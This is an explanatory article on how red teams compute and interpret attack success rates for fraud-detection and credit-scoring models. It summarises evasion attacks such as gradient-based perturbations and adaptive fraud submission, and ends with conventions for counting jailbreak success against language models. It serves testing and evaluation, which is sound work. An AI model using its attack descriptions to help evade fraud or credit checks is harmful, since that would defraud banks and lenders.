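# Adversarial Success Rate as a Red-Team Indicator for Machine-Learning Models: What It Does and Does Not Measure

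## Red teams, financial models and the attack success rate

The attack success rate, or adversarial success rate, is the share of attacks on a machine-learning model that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. They report the rate for image classifiers, spam filters, chatbots and, in finance, models that screen card payments for fraud or grade loan applications. A bank may then quote the rate as a single measure of how well its model withstands attack. Readers need to know how a fraud or credit model reaches a decision, and what the red team was trying to do to it, to interpret that figure.

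### Red teaming and ordinary validation

Red teaming of this kind has a long history in cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" against an organisation, to improve its defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues for merging AI and cybersecurity red teams, stresses that cybersecurity red teams work from realistic models of the adversary and under formal rules of engagement.

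The phrase has become broader in machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work on attacks against AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines red teaming as a structured testing effort that often adopts adversarial methods to find flaws, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Two teams that report "red-team results" may therefore have done quite different work. One may have spent weeks imitating a particular kind of fraudster, while the other ran a library of standard attacks overnight.

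Banks already test their models in other ways. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as covering the soundness of a model's design, analysis of its outcomes, and monitoring once it is in use. Outcomes analysis is the closest to an ordinary accuracy test. Validators compare the model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid. The regulators also count "effective challenge" as part of sound practice, meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing to bring about changes.

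Outcomes analysis and red teaming differ mainly in where their inputs come from. In outcomes analysis, validators measure how often the model was wrong on payments or applications as they arrived. A red team makes its own inputs and searches for ones the model gets wrong. A model can therefore pass outcomes analysis and do badly against a red team, and the red team's result does not estimate how often the model fails in daily use.

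### From a score to a decision

Most of these models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as genuine and fraudulent. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook on card fraud, describes the usual setup. The system takes a transaction's features, such as the amount and the time of day, and outputs a fraud score, which can be treated as a probability between 0 and 1. The bank picks a threshold and counts payments that score above it as fraudulent and all others as genuine. A credit model can work the same way, scoring the risk of default instead of fraud, although some lenders sort applicants into several grades rather than two classes.

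Each decision then has one of four outcomes. A fraudulent payment that the model flags is a true positive, and one that it lets pass is a false negative. An honest payment that the model flags is a false positive, and one that it lets pass is a true negative. "Positive" refers to what the model is meant to detect, so in fraud detection the positive cases are the fraudulent payments.

The handbook works through an example of ten payments. Two are frauds, with scores of 0.9 and 0.35, and the eight genuine payments score between 0 and 0.45. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags only the fraud that scores 0.9. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags both frauds and two genuine payments. The model and its scores are the same, but the bank has accepted two false alarms to catch one more fraud. The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower a payment's score. Someone whose fraudulent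 payment scores 0.9 must bring it down to 0.5 in the first case and to 0.3 in the second.

Three common measures follow from counting the four outcomes:

| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions, out of all decisions | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Recall | frauds that the model flags, out of all frauds | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Precision | frauds that the model flags, out of everything it flags | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

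Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary, unattacked inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them. Google warns in its machine-learning course that plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare, as fraud is.

A fourth measure, ROC AUC, does not depend on any one threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of honest cases that the model wrongly flags, at every threshold. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* presents the area under this curve (the AUC) as an overall performance score. The AUC is also, as Google explains, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The ten payments above make sixteen pairs of one fraud and one honest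 payment, and the fraud has the higher score in fourteen of them, so the AUC is 0.875.

### Evasion and other kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at decision time so that the model misclassifies it, without altering the model or its training data. Loan applications are a simple example, because applicants supply some of the data themselves and benefit from a better result. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) studied applications to LendingClub, an online lending platform that graded each applicant from A to G. Interest rates were about 5 to 8% for grade A and about 25 to 29% for grade G, and moving to the neighbouring grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points.

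LendingClub's own model was proprietary, so the researchers built a substitute. They trained a neural network on 421,095 applications from 2015 to predict the grade from 50 features, and it reached 94.46% accuracy on test data. Changing the numerical features by an average of 1.3% each made the network misclassify 95% of the applications. One of their simpler attacks did not use the network's internal workings and changed only the ratio of loan to income. It was less efficient than the best attack but still moved many applications to a different grade, and the researchers point out that an applicant could produce such a change just by rounding a figure.

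The 95% may not carry over to real lenders, because the network was a stand-in and the attacks could alter 44 numerical features, including the FICO score, a credit score that applicants cannot simply retype. The attacks were therefore not limited to feasible changes, meaning those that a real attacker could make and that leave a valid application or transaction. The headline result measures how sensitive the network was to small changes in general, not what a dishonest applicant could have achieved.

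Vassilev and colleagues distinguish evasion from several other attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters so that the model learns the wrong thing. In model extraction, the attacker works out the model's architecture or parameters, in effect copying it. In a data privacy attack, the attacker uses the model to learn about its training records, such as whether they include a given person's. These attacks can support one another, since an attacker with a good copy of a model can practise evasion on the copy first. However, an evasion success rate does not measure how well a model resists the other attacks.

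### The threat model

Someone has to define the attacker's goal before anyone can count successes. A threat model describes this goal, along with what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. The resources are often defined by an attack budget, a set of limits on the size of the changes, the number of attempts or the computing time.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. In one illustration, Sarkar and colleagues altered three inputs by up to 4% and moved a loan from grade A to grade B. A researcher who wants to show that the network is fragile could count this mistake as a success, but an applicant who wanted a cheaper loan would have ended up with a more expensive one.

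Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two extremes of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real criminals know this much, and testers assume it mainly to see how a model fares in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the resulting decisions. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between. A related term is the adaptive attack, which is designed with the model's defences in mind rather than fixed beforehand.

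In practice, researchers apply these labels loosely. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked models that read a bank client's sequence of card transactions and predict, for example, whether the client will default on a loan. Several of their attacks only add purchases at the end of the sequence, because a client can seldom rewrite past ones. The researchers trained the target model on 65% of each dataset and a substitute model on the remaining 35%, then used the substitute to develop the attacks. The attacks changed or added no more than two transactions on average and fooled the target with a probability of at least 0.8.

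The attacker in this experiment never sees the target model but is unusually well informed, holding more than a third of a bank's own dataset. Fursov and colleagues describe this as a realistic black-box scenario. Vassilev and colleagues, however, list access to data with the same distribution as the training data among the common gray-box assumptions, and by that standard the experiment is gray-box. Comparing two success rates therefore requires checking what each attacker had, as well as how the scenario was labeled.

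### The rate and a running example

The simplest form of the attack success rate appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection from the intergovernmental economic organisation:

attack success rate = (successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks) × 100%

Outside contributors write the catalogue's entries, and the OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse them. The formula is therefore a convention with no official standing. It counts an attack as successful if it makes a model misclassify or produce an incorrect output, which would include moving the loan from A to B. A stricter rate counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Researchers also differ over which attempts belong in the denominator.

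Both numbers are needed in any case. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to claim unemployment benefits by fooling its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. This is strong evidence that people try evasion outside the laboratory, but the figure counts only attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate.

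A reported rate should be compared with a baseline, which is the result without the attack or with a trivial one. For language models, a judge decides whether an attack succeeded, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a past payment, rarely comes with a known correct label. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model.

A key performance indicator is a number that an organisation tracks over time, usually against a target, to tell whether an activity is going as it should. A fraud department, for example, might track the share of frauds it catches each month. The attack success rate becomes such an indicator when a bank repeats its red-team test at intervals and sets a maximum for the rate. A low rate does not guarantee that a model is safe, if only because the rate also falls when the red team gets worse at attacking. The OECD catalogue entry therefore goes too far when it says that monitoring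 and minimising the rate "ensures the safe and trustworthy deployment of AI systems".

An invented example makes the counting concrete. Suppose that a bank's model screens 100,000 card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 990 honest payments:

| Invented example, before the attack | Model flags the payment | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
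| Fraudulent payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All payments | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

A red team then alters the 900 frauds that the model caught and submits them again. This time 540 pass, and the model flags the other 360. The red team does not use the 100 frauds that the model had already missed, or any of the honest payments.

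## Why high accuracy says little about security

If a bank's fraud model is 99% accurate, it is right about 99% of the payments the bank normally receives. It could still be wrong about any share of the payments that someone designs to fool it. This is true of every classifier, because accuracy is an average over normal inputs and attackers choose unusual ones. Accuracy is even less informative for fraud models, because fraud is so rare that errors on it barely change the figure.

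### Averages and chosen inputs

Accuracy is an average over the inputs a model normally receives, but an attacker chooses the inputs. A model can be right on almost all normal inputs and still be wrong on the ones an attacker would choose, so high accuracy does not bound the error rate under attack.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let f(x) be the model's decision on an input x, and y the correct label. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could submit, including x itself. Then:

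clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x) ]

Both probabilities are over ordinary inputs x. Robust accuracy can be as low as zero, but it cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. A real test covers only some of the inputs in A(x), so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

Suppose a fraud model approves every payment to one small class of merchants, and no fraudster has used those merchants yet. The gap does not lower the model's accuracy, because every past payment to them was honest. Testing the model on more past payments would not reveal it, however many were used. Once a fraudster finds the gap, every fraudulent payment to those merchants will succeed. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. Ordinary validation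 assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker has no reason to stick to that distribution.

A model's performance on a bank's fraud records carries some information about security, because the frauds in them were committed by people trying to get past the bank's controls. But those were the controls in place at the time, and attackers can adapt to a new model. The records also label as fraud only what somebody eventually noticed.

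The second premise is also a matter of degree. An applicant who can change only one figure on a form has a much smaller set A(x) than one who can invent a whole financial history, and the smaller the set, the closer robust accuracy must be to clean accuracy. The argument therefore shows that a bank cannot judge from accuracy alone whether its model is secure, not that accurate models are insecure.

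### When the bad cases are rare

A widely used public dataset of card payments holds 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. Only 492, or 0.17%, are fraudulent, so a model that flags nothing is 99.83% accurate. The dataset's description on OpenML, a repository of public datasets, warns that this kind of accuracy is "not meaningful for unbalanced classification". *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, gives the same warning.

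Rarity also hides the effect of an attack. If the attacker alters only frauds, the model's decisions on honest payments stay the same, and so:

fall in accuracy = share of payments that are fraudulent × fall in recall

In the running example, 1% of the payments are fraudulent and the red team gets 540 of them past the model:

| Running example | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the attack | 98.91% | 90% |
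| Model after the attack | 98.37% | 36% |
| A model that flags nothing | 99.00% | 0% |

Recall falls by 54 percentage points, but accuracy falls by only 0.54 points. Someone who monitored only accuracy could mistake the change for ordinary variation. The model that flags nothing has the highest accuracy of the three, although it is useless. In the public card data, where fraud is even rarer, an attack that took recall from 100% to zero would lower accuracy by only 0.17 points.

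This second argument depends on bad cases being rare, so it is weaker in credit scoring. About a fifth of the loans in the public LendingClub data end in default, so an attack that lowers recall by 25 points lowers accuracy by about 5 points.

### An attack on a card-fraud model

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the public card data in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, on 80% of the transactions and tested it on the rest. They added synthetic frauds to offset the imbalance between fraudulent and legitimate transactions.

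Fok and colleagues used a white-box attack called the fast gradient sign method. It works out whether raising or lowering each feature would make the model more wrong, then moves all the features by the same amount, each in its harmful direction. They applied it only to frauds that the model had caught, and set the amount at 2.2.

| Logistic regression | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
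| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The counts here are estimates from the rounded figures. The test set held about 57,000 payments, about 100 of them fraudulent. The model caught about 93 of the frauds, and the attack got 36 of those 93 through, a success rate of about 39%. Accuracy fell from roughly 99.2% to 99.1%, a change too small to show in the rounded figures. A model that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy than either, at 99.8%.

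Fok and colleagues also varied the size of the shift. Recall fell steadily until the shift reached 2.2 and then stayed at 0.56. They suggest that the method has a maximum effectiveness, perhaps because larger changes push the frauds too far from their original distribution. But a logistic regression's score depends on a weighted sum of the features, so moving every feature further in the direction that lowers the score should keep lowering it until all the frauds pass. The plateau more likely comes from how the attack was run. For instance, when the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the method then leaves the payment unchanged. If so, the true recall under this attack would be lower than 0.56.

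The researchers then tested whether the 36 altered frauds that had passed the logistic regression would also get past a different kind of model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest let 34 of them (94%) pass. It had made only five errors on unaltered payments. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether those five were missed frauds or false alarms, but either way the alterations must account for at least 29 of the 34.

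The 94% is a share of only the frauds that had already evaded the logistic regression. That model still caught about 57 of the 93 attempts, and these were never tested on the forest. About 37% of all attempts evaded both models. Even so, the result is bad news for a bank that hopes to gain safety by running a second model of a different type, since most of the frauds that evaded the first model also evaded the second.

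A more serious objection is that the attack changed values a fraudster cannot set directly. To protect cardholders, the dataset's publishers replaced most of the original columns with 28 principal components, which are mathematical mixtures of the originals, and left only the time and the amount unchanged. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moves by 2.2 seconds, and each of the 28 components also moves by 2.2. A fraudster would have to find a real payment whose original details produced all 28 new values at once, and there may be no such payment. Nobody outside the bank can check, because, as Zeng and colleagues note, the anonymised columns have no meaning against which to test whether a record is valid.

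The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what card fraudsters can do, but much better evidence about the limits of accuracy as a measure. Regardless of how the records were altered, the model missed 44% of the frauds in the attacked test set, and its reported accuracy did not change.

### Would recall or AUC do better?

A bank could report recall instead of accuracy. This would address the rarity of fraud, because recall excludes honest payments, but the first argument would still apply, because banks normally compute recall on frauds that nobody has altered for the test. The logistic regression's recall of 0.92 before the attack would have looked reassuring. AUC has the same limitation, since banks normally compute it on unaltered cases too.

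Credit data offer a good test of whether these measures predict robustness. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, built a benchmark of attacks on neural networks that work with tables of data. One of its five tasks uses about 1.2 million LendingClub loans, and the model has to predict from the application whether the borrower will default. The attack tried to make the networks approve loans that later defaulted, within limits on the size of the changes and on what counts as a valid record. The results for five network designs with ordinary training were:

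| Network | Accuracy, all loans | AUC | Defaults caught, no attack | Defaults caught, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 65.6% | 0.722 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| STG | 64.6% | 0.709 | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| VIME | 64.5% | 0.714 | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| RLN | 64.1% | 0.719 | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 63.3% | 0.717 | 69.5% | 7.9% |

In the terms used here, the last two columns show recall on defaulted loans before and after the attack. Simonetto and colleagues label them clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that they cover all loans. But the attack targeted only loans that defaulted, and the "clean accuracy" figures match the networks' recall on defaults to within a percentage point, while differing more from their accuracy on the whole test set. The two columns can fairly be compared because they describe the same class of loans.

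Under attack, STG has by far the highest recall of the five networks in the benchmark. Without an attack, it has the lowest recall and AUC but the second-highest accuracy over all loans, where TabTransformer comes last. It is therefore safer to conclude that none of the ordinary measures would have picked out STG than that the least accurate network was the most robust. Without an attack, the five networks are within about three points of each other on recall and within 0.013 on AUC. Under attack, they range from catching no defaults to catching more than half.

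None of them reaches the 80% accuracy of a model that approves every loan, which is another sign that accuracy means little here. STG learns to switch off features it does not need. This may have helped it resist the attack by leaving fewer useful features to change, but the benchmark does not establish this.

Newer results show the same pattern with smaller differences. Niewzwaag and colleagues used about 396,000 LendingClub loans and let the attacker alter only features that an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Their three models, a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, had AUCs between 0.901 and 0.905. Under the most damaging of four attacks, recall on defaults fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for the logistic regression, from 0.77 to 0.70 for the neural network and from 0.76 to 0.51 for the transformer. The transformer had the highest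 AUC on ordinary data but the lowest recall under attack, while the neural network had the lowest AUC and the highest recall under attack. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off between AUC and security, but they show that models with nearly equal AUCs can differ in how well they withstand attack.

One could go further and compute AUC on the attacked data instead. That is a real improvement, though it can still understate the harm. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested the logistic regression with random corruption of the data and with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will reverse a decision:

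| Logistic regression | AUC | Recall on defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.904 | 0.758 |
| Random corruption | 0.861 | 0.737 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.562 |

Random corruption lowered AUC slightly more than DeepFool did, but DeepFool lowered recall far more. This is probably because DeepFool moves a bad loan just past the approval threshold and stops. The loan still looks riskier than most good loans, so the ranking hardly changes, but the lender now approves it. A lender's losses depend on which loans it approves, so recall at the threshold it uses is more relevant than AUC.

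For rare events, both OpenML and Zeng and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises how precision changes as the model catches more of the bad cases. A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of bad cases in the data. PR-AUC reveals poor fraud detection that accuracy would hide, but when calculated on unattacked data, it, like the other measures, doesn't show how the model performs under attack. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of a neural network, attacks reduced PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005 on simulated card payments but only from 0.683 to 0.598 on the public card data, despite the similar starting scores. On LendingClub loans it fell from 0.308 to 0.105, below the 0.20 of a random ranking. These attacks could produce impossible records. When Zeng and colleagues limited the attacker to valid records and to features that an attacker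 could plausibly change, PR-AUC on the simulated card payments fell only to 0.501, but on LendingClub loans it still fell to 0.105.

### Do accuracy and robustness go together?

Some of the benchmark's results suggest that clean accuracy can indicate robustness. Simonetto and colleagues also trained their networks adversarially, adding attacked examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. They repeated both ordinary and adversarial training with several kinds of synthetic data added. Among the credit models, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy was 0.15 with ordinary training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.76 with adversarial training. A bank that trains its models adversarially might conclude that it can return to monitoring clean accuracy.

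Part of that correlation is automatic. A default that the model misses without an attack also counts as missed under attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. When adversarial training works, robust accuracy rises almost to the clean figure, so the two move together. TabTransformer, for instance, caught 73.9% of defaults without an attack and 70.3% with one.

Two very weak models also raise the correlation considerably. The 0.76 figure appears to cover 29 models, after excluding those that gave every applicant the same answer. Two of the 29 catch fewer than one default in six even without an attack, so they inevitably score low on both measures. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.56.

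Adversarial training does not always work, either. After it, VIME caught 65.5% of defaults on clean data but only 10.4% under attack. A version of TabTransformer caught nearly the same share on clean data, 66.5%, and still caught 62.8% under attack. Clean accuracy is informative about security only for models on which the training worked, and the bank has to attack a model to find out whether it did.

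Even a good result after adversarial training can be misleading. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained their transformer on examples from the fast gradient sign method, it caught 68% of defaults on ordinary data and 94% of those altered by the same method. The researchers explain that the attack always shifts the features by a fixed amount, and that the model had learned to recognise the shift. A real applicant would notice that altering the form made detection more likely and submit the original. The 94% therefore measures how well the model recognises one attack, and its recall against applicants who can choose whether to alter their forms can be no higher than 68%.

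### Probabilities as well as decisions

Accuracy and recall depend on which side of a threshold each case falls. Lenders often also use the score itself, such as to set an interest rate, so it matters whether the score is a reliable probability. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 20% of the loans it gives a 20% chance of default do default. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bands, takes the gap between the predicted and actual default rates in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of loans in each band.

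*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) measured how an attack affects the calibration of a small neural network that predicted credit defaults. The strongest attack was projected gradient descent, which applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps.

| Credit model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
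| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |

Accuracy fell by 7 points, less than a tenth of its original value, while the calibration error nearly doubled. A lender that used these scores to price loans would have been misled even about some applicants whose decisions did not change. Adversarial training reduced the calibration error under attack to about 0.03, lower than the original model's error without an attack. But it raised AUC under attack only to 0.666, so the model was hardly better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

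The direction of the error matters too. Baviskar reports that the attacked model overestimated the risk of loans with high scores. The attack pushed each case towards whichever answer was wrong, so it made good borrowers look risky and risky ones look good. Applicants who want approval would only try to make risky borrowers look good, so a lender facing them should expect its model to underestimate risk.

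This study deserves less weight than the others. It does not name its credit dataset, and although the abstract mentions fraud detection, the paper only outlines how the method would extend to it. One of its references still has a placeholder instead of an identifying number. The finding that calibration can deteriorate under attack is plausible, but the exact figures need replication.

### What accuracy is still needed for

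Accuracy still matters, because robustness alone is trivial to achieve. A model that rejects every applicant has an attack success rate of zero, since no attempt to gain approval can succeed.

In the benchmark, one version of TabNet rejected every loan after adversarial training with a certain kind of synthetic data. It caught 100% of defaults with or without an attack, but its accuracy over all loans was only 20.1%, the share of loans that defaulted. Another version approved every loan. Its accuracy was 79.9%, the highest of any credit model in the benchmark, but it caught no defaults under any conditions. AUC would not have revealed either problem. It was 0.683 for the version that rejected every loan and 0.656 for the one that approved every loan, because both still ranked loans reasonably well, even though each version's scores all fell on one side of the threshold.

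The same trade-off appears in a milder form among models that do work. The most robust of these in the credit task, an STG trained adversarially and with synthetic data, still caught 81.2% of defaults under attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a later study of models pre-trained for use on new tables, found that two leading examples, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, had poor robustness. The paper cites 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on the same loans, a level its own defence could not reach.

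That robustness came with low accuracy, as the STG model with the 81.2% figure classified only 50.5% of all loans correctly. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 63% of all loans as likely defaults, including about 58% of those that borrowers went on to repay. A lender that chose this model for its resistance to attack would therefore turn away more than half of its good customers.

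## How the rate is computed: what is counted, and out of what

The OECD catalogue gives the formula as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. To apply it, a red team has to make several decisions: which cases to attack, what goal to set, how to run the attack, how to handle invalid results, which attempts count as successes, how to combine the results into one figure, and how to estimate that figure's uncertainty. These decisions can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

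### Choosing the cases

In the running example, the red team altered the 900 frauds that the model had caught, and 540 of them passed. The attack success rate is 540 ÷ 900 = 60%. The model had also missed 100 frauds, which the red team left unaltered. Including them in both numbers gives the share of all fraud that gets through, which is 640 ÷ 1,000 = 64%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 60% is the share of correct decisions that the attack turned into wrong ones, while the 64% is the share of all fraud that passes, including fraud the model would have missed anyway. A model that misses half of all fraud would score 50% on the second measure without any attack, so the first is the better measure of the attack itself. The 39% and 44% from the card-fraud experiment by Fok and colleagues differ in the same way.

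The gap widens when the red team attacks both classes. *Extending XReason*, a 2025 study of a model that separates network attacks from normal traffic, altered all 8,853 samples in a test set and changed the model's decision on 2,821 of them. *Extending XReason* (2025) gives three rates for this one run:

| Cases counted | Decisions changed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 2,821 | 8,853 | 31.9% |
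| Samples the model had flagged as attacks | 2,044 | 3,058 | 66.8% |
| Samples the model had judged normal | 777 | 5,795 | 13.4% |

An intruder wants flagged traffic to pass as normal, so 66.8% is the relevant figure. The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the mix of samples. If the model had flagged only 1% of the traffic, the same two rates would have given an overall rate of about 14%.

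### From the rate to robust accuracy

Some researchers publish robust accuracy instead of an attack success rate. Under certain conditions, one follows from the other:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the 1,000 frauds in the running example, clean accuracy equals recall, which is 90%. The formula gives 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 36%, which matches the recall after the attack.

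The formula holds only if all three figures describe the same cases. The model's accuracy over all 100,000 payments was 98.91%, and multiplying that by 0.40 gives 39.6%, but the true accuracy after the attack was 98.37%. The red team's success rate does not apply to the honest payments because it never altered them. The formula also requires that the red team attack only cases the model classified correctly, and that existing errors still count as errors. If the red team altered the 100 missed frauds too, the model might catch a few by accident, and robust accuracy would be higher than the formula predicts. A real fraudster would have no reason to alter a payment that already passes.

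*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks on models that use tables of data, gives a simpler relation for attacks on correctly classified inputs only, robust accuracy = 1 − attack success rate. This is the same formula with clean accuracy at 100%, since every input counted was classified correctly before the attack. In the running example it gives 360 of 900, or 40%. Two reports on the same attack could therefore give robust accuracy as 36% of all inputs or 40% of the correctly classified ones.

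The credit-scoring tests by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, meet the conditions, so the attack success rates can be worked out from the published accuracies:

| Network and training | Defaults caught, no attack | Defaults caught, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 69.5% | 7.9% | 89% |
| STG, ordinary | 66.4% | 53.6% | 19% |
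| STG, adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 22% |
| TabNet, adversarial | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined |

STG has similar attack success rates with and without adversarial training, but under attack the version without it catches more than four times as many defaults. The adversarially trained version catches so few defaults even before an attack that the attacker has few correct predictions to overturn. The adversarially trained TabNet catches none, so its attack success rate can't be computed. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the clean accuracy on the same cases.

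### Fixing the goal and the length of the attack

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) counts a fraudulent payment as a success only if it gets past both a machine-learning model and a set of fixed rules. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test to malware. It counts a malicious program as a success only if the classifier labels it harmless and a second system does not place it among the samples, usually 500, that a human analyst will inspect.

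Each added condition for success either lowers the rate or leaves it unchanged. If the bank's analysts review some of the 540 altered payments that passed the model and stop 90 of them, the success rate against the model is still 60%, but the rate against the bank as a whole is 450 ÷ 900 = 50%.

The length of the attack matters too if the attacker learns along the way. Lunghi and colleagues built a program that submits fraudulent payments, sees which ones pass and adjusts the next ones. In one test it attacked a random forest on simulated card payments and could set every feature:

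| Payments counted | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 | 15% | 45 |
| First 1,000 | 37% | 370 |
| First 4,000 | 75% | 3,000 |

All three rates are averaged from the start of the attack, so they include the early failures. Between the 1,000th payment and the 4,000th, about 2,630 of 3,000 passed, or 88%. This is closer than the 75% for the whole campaign to what the bank would face from a fraudster who has already learned.

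### Invalid results

Attack programs often produce records that could not exist. Dyrmishi and colleagues list three common faults. The attack may change a value that a real attacker could not change, such as a date of birth. It may also put an impossible value in a field or break a relation between fields, such as total debt equalling the sum of mortgage and card debt. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack without limits to prevent these faults wrote values as high as 247,739 into a field that holds a category code.

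The red team can ignore the problem, count invalid records as failures or drop them from the calculation. Suppose that 180 of the 540 altered payments that passed turn out to be invalid, and that all the others are valid:

| Treatment of the 180 invalid payments | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 540 ÷ 900 | 60% |
| Dropped | 360 ÷ 720 | 50% |
| Counted as failures | 360 ÷ 900 | 40% |

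Dropping them can even reverse a comparison between attacks. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, attacked a neural network that predicts which customers will buy a bank's services. They report how often each attack fooled the model, how often its records were valid and how often both were true, all as shares of the records attacked. The last column below follows from their figures:

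| Attack | Fooled the model | Valid | Both | Success rate if invalid records are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard projected gradient descent | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Attack adapted to tables, with repair of invalid records | 54.5% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 50% |

If the researchers drop invalid records, the standard attack has a 100% success rate, because every valid record it produced fooled the model. But it produced a valid record for only about one case in twenty. The adapted attack produced a usable result almost six times as often.

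Counting invalid records as failures, as Simonetto and colleagues also do, is therefore the safer convention, but it can make a model look strong when the attack is poor. Standard projected gradient descent would have a success rate of only 4.9% against this network, mainly because it kept producing records that broke the rules of the data. Readers need the number of invalid records to tell a robust model from a poor attack.

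The validity check can also be wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues derived their validity rules automatically from the data. About 12% of genuine test records broke at least one rule, while about a quarter of the records they had deliberately corrupted broke none. With a much weaker set of rules, their attack's success rate rose from about 30% to about 78%.

### Records, payments, victims and goals

Whether a fraud threshold or a fallible judge decides which attempts succeeded, the red team must then choose what to count.

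Suppose the 900 altered payments came from 300 stolen cards, with three payments on each. With 540 successes, the success rate per payment is 60%. The share of cardholders who lose money could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because the successes might fall on only 180 cards or be spread over all 300. The share of cards on which all three payments pass could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The same test can therefore produce very different rates, depending on whether the rate is calculated per payment or per victim, and on how many payments have to succeed.

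Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading for language models. The published figure is usually the share of goals reached, such as getting help with a phishing website, and the attacker may have made hundreds of attempts at each goal. Most such studies count a goal as reached if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for testers who care about reliability: an attack succeeds only if every repeat works. More attempts can only raise the rate under the usual rule and lower it under the stricter one.

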